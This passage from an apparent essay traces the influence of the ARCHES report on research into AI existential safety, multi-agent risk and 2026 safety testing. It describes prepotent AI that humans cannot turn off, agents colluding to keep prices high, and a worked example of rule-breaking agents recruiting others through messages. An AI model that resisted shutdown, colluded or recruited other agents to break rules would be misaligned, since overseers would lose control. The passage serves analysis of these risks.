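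The labels "vertical" and "horizontal" divide problems differently from ARCHES. Vertical problems have one clear principal, such as a person who wants an assistant program to do as it is told. Horizontal problems have several principals whose preferences all count. This resembles the distinction between one stakeholder and many, but it doesn't count AI systems. A farmer with one harvester and a farmer with a dozen both have a vertical problem, although the dozen harvesters can block one another at a gate. ARCHES separates these two cases because it counts systems, while the vertical and horizontal labels are easier to apply because nobody has to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

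Dafoe and colleagues measured a gap in the research, which ARCHES had not done. They used keywords to sort papers on multi-agent problems by whether the parties' interests conflicted completely, partly or not at all. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, such as chess or two-player poker, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a rough way to classify papers, as the authors acknowledge, and chess had been popular partly because it is mathematically convenient. But the result gave machine learning researchers a specific reason to change what they studied, and that reason did not depend on any view about extinction.

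ARCHES and the paper by Dafoe and colleagues both discuss self-driving cars and warn that machines that cooperate well could shut others out. These similarities don't show that ARCHES influenced the paper. Self-driving cars were the obvious example of AI systems interacting in public, and Dafoe and colleagues cite decades of research on how groups of programs bargain and coordinate.

### From 2021 to 2025

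Critch returned to the subject in March 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, which mentions ARCHES once, in a list of earlier successes, for its treatment of unemployment as a path to extinction. Critch wants researchers to look for the feedback that keeps a harmful process going, such as competitive pressure to automate, rather than ask how many parties there are. Counting the parties isn't enough to find this feedback, since ten firms in a destructive race and ten firms with a working agreement are both multi/multi.

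Forum readers noticed the essay. Critch's author page lists 271 points and 64 comments for it, compared with 204 points and 37 comments for the 2020 essay. Dozens of other posts link to it, including one from March 2026, but links show only that people read something or thought it worth mentioning.

Ten months after ARCHES came out, Critch was not satisfied. He complained that the researchers who thought technically about extinction hardly overlapped with those who thought technically about group behaviour. His main example of a crossover was the cooperative AI paper, but he pointed out that Joel Leibo of DeepMind, who co-wrote it, was not on the company's safety team.

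In 2023, Critch and Russell wrote that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risks had so far focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system. They presented their own taxonomy as expanding that focus "somewhat". It keeps the decision tree but no longer limits it to extinction. Their remark about earlier papers is the best evidence against ARCHES having had a large early effect on research, because Critch co-wrote ARCHES and had good reason to notice one.

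Some of the thinking in ARCHES reached later reviewers through a successor, the 2023 taxonomy, whether or not they had read the original. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of published risk classifications, includes the taxonomy, which was found in a systematic search. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* also lists it in its references.

Krueger returned to the theme mainly in "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025), which he wrote with Jan Kulveit and four others. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI takes over that work, these institutions may stop serving people even if no AI system rebels. The paper extends the idea of economic displacement in ARCHES to culture and government.

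A month later, Lewis Hammond and several dozen co-authors published "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the kind of research Dafoe and colleagues had called for. The paper divides failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in one another's way, as the harvesters do at the gate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when shops' programs keep prices high.

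Hammond's report classifies what goes wrong among the agents, whereas ARCHES classifies situations by how many humans and AI systems are involved. One company's fleet of AI systems could miscoordinate or collude, and ARCHES would class both as single/multi. Knowing which of these happened is more useful for choosing a remedy, while the count is more useful for identifying whose instructions the systems have to reconcile. Hammond's report is closer in approach to the cooperative AI programme than to ARCHES.

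### Why "prepotent" did not spread

Critch had two aims for ARCHES, one of which was to introduce the concept of prepotence, and CHAI's announcement featured the concept. But when Critch defined existential safety, alignment and related terms six months later, he did not define prepotence. A commenter on LessWrong used the word in 2020 while praising the passage on AI pollution, and a later essay on terminology examined the word. The works that followed mostly describe the danger in other terms, such as loss of control, structural risk or disempowerment.

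The definition of prepotent AI is hard to use because engineers can't measure in a laboratory what a united humanity could stop. But anyone can count, at least roughly, the people and AI systems in a situation, which is probably why Christiano could use that count in an argument without defining it.

Short descriptions of prepotence tend to lose part of its meaning. On his web page for the report, Critch describes prepotent AI as, roughly, AI that is transformative and "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated human effort. This description doesn't distinguish between switching a system off and stopping its effects, and "very difficult" is weaker than "unstoppable". Critch refers readers to the report for the precise version, but those who read only the short one will learn an idea close to "loss of control", which was already a familiar phrase.

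The term "existential safety" was more successful, and Burden et al. use it in their history as the name of the whole field. The report's classification of delegation by the number of humans and AI systems had more limited success. It was useful in forum debates around Critch, but the two large cooperative AI reports created their own categories.

### What safety tests examine in 2026

Developers and governments still mostly test individual models and do not routinely test groups of AI agents before deployment, so the view from many systems has not fully taken hold. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer tests each new model and adds safeguards if it reaches a threshold. The legal limits on computing power in Europe and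 three American states likewise apply to the training of one model, and Britain's AISI scores each model separately in its self-replication tests.

Testing models is sensible up to a point, since a group of agents that can't hack will probably not become good at hacking. But some properties of a group depend on how people connect the agents. Suppose an agent that breaks a rule posts a message inviting others to join in. Each agent that reads the message has a 5% chance of joining, and every agent that joins posts an invitation of its own to a new set of readers. The outcome depends on how many agents read each message:

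- With 10 readers, each message recruits 0.5 agents on average. An incident involves two agents on average and then dies out.
- With 18 readers, each message recruits 0.9 agents, and the average incident involves ten.
- With 30 readers, each message recruits 1.5 agents, and an incident can spread through the whole population.

The model is identical in all three cases, so no test of a single agent could distinguish them. An evaluator who knew the 5% figure would still need to know how many agents would run and which could read one another's messages. Those facts depend on the deployment, and a customer may change them long after the developer has finished testing.

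Investigators studied a large population of agents after the Hugging Face incident, but they were investigating an accident, not doing a routine check.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* in August 2026. It distinguishes failures in how agents interact from failures in the practices meant to govern them, and it pairs the governance failures with controls. One setting it considers tightly restricts what agents may do. In another, general-purpose agents take part in "polycentric" governance, in which authority is spread over several centres. This is close to what Critch and Krueger call multi/multi delegation. The document is more than a hundred pages long and includes a section on open problems. A government department is now treating as a practical matter what ARCHES presented as research for a distant future,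 although the document offers guidance on risks and does not set a test that systems must pass.

### What would have happened without it

ARCHES originated the concept of prepotence. It also classified delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, which none of the four texts of 2019 did. It was also new in connecting an unusually wide range of computer science research to extinction and discussing the possible harms of each research direction. The discussions of harm followed a 2018 proposal by a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht, who argued that reviewers should require papers to consider negative effects. Critch and Krueger quote the group at length.

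Much of the report's contribution was organisational. ARCHES gave people worried about extinction an overview of neighbouring fields, such as fairness and social choice, and a short way to say which part of a problem they were discussing. It also made the dispute between Critch and Christiano easier to follow.

The cooperative AI programme would very probably have gone ahead without ARCHES, because it already had a draft, a team at a leading laboratory and a long research tradition. Commercial pressure also favoured this research. In 2020, Critch scored the neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning at 4 out of 10 and predicted that it would fall to 0 by 2030. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources opens its summary by observing that organisations are rapidly deploying AI agents, which would be a reason to study them even without ARCHES.

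The report most plausibly influenced the later work of its own authors, Critch and Krueger. Critch says his 2020 views came mostly from writing it, and he cited it in 2021. The report is also an obvious source of Krueger's interest in gradual loss of control, although he might have reached the same subject through Christiano's post or Alexander's.

Critch set a demanding standard for influence. In his 2020 essay, he wrote that computer scientists help most by anticipating what society will demand of AI companies and finding methods to meet those demands in advance. A company can much more easily call a demand unreasonable when the method for meeting it is ten years away than when the method already exists. He thought research on fairness and interpretability had worked this way.

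ARCHES has not yet led to research that regulators can use on its most distinctive subjects. Direction 26, for example, had produced no theory for governments to use when they set limits on computing power. Anyone who now wants to require tests of whole populations of AI agents faces a similar shortage of methods, and a developer could fairly object that there is no agreed way to run such a test.
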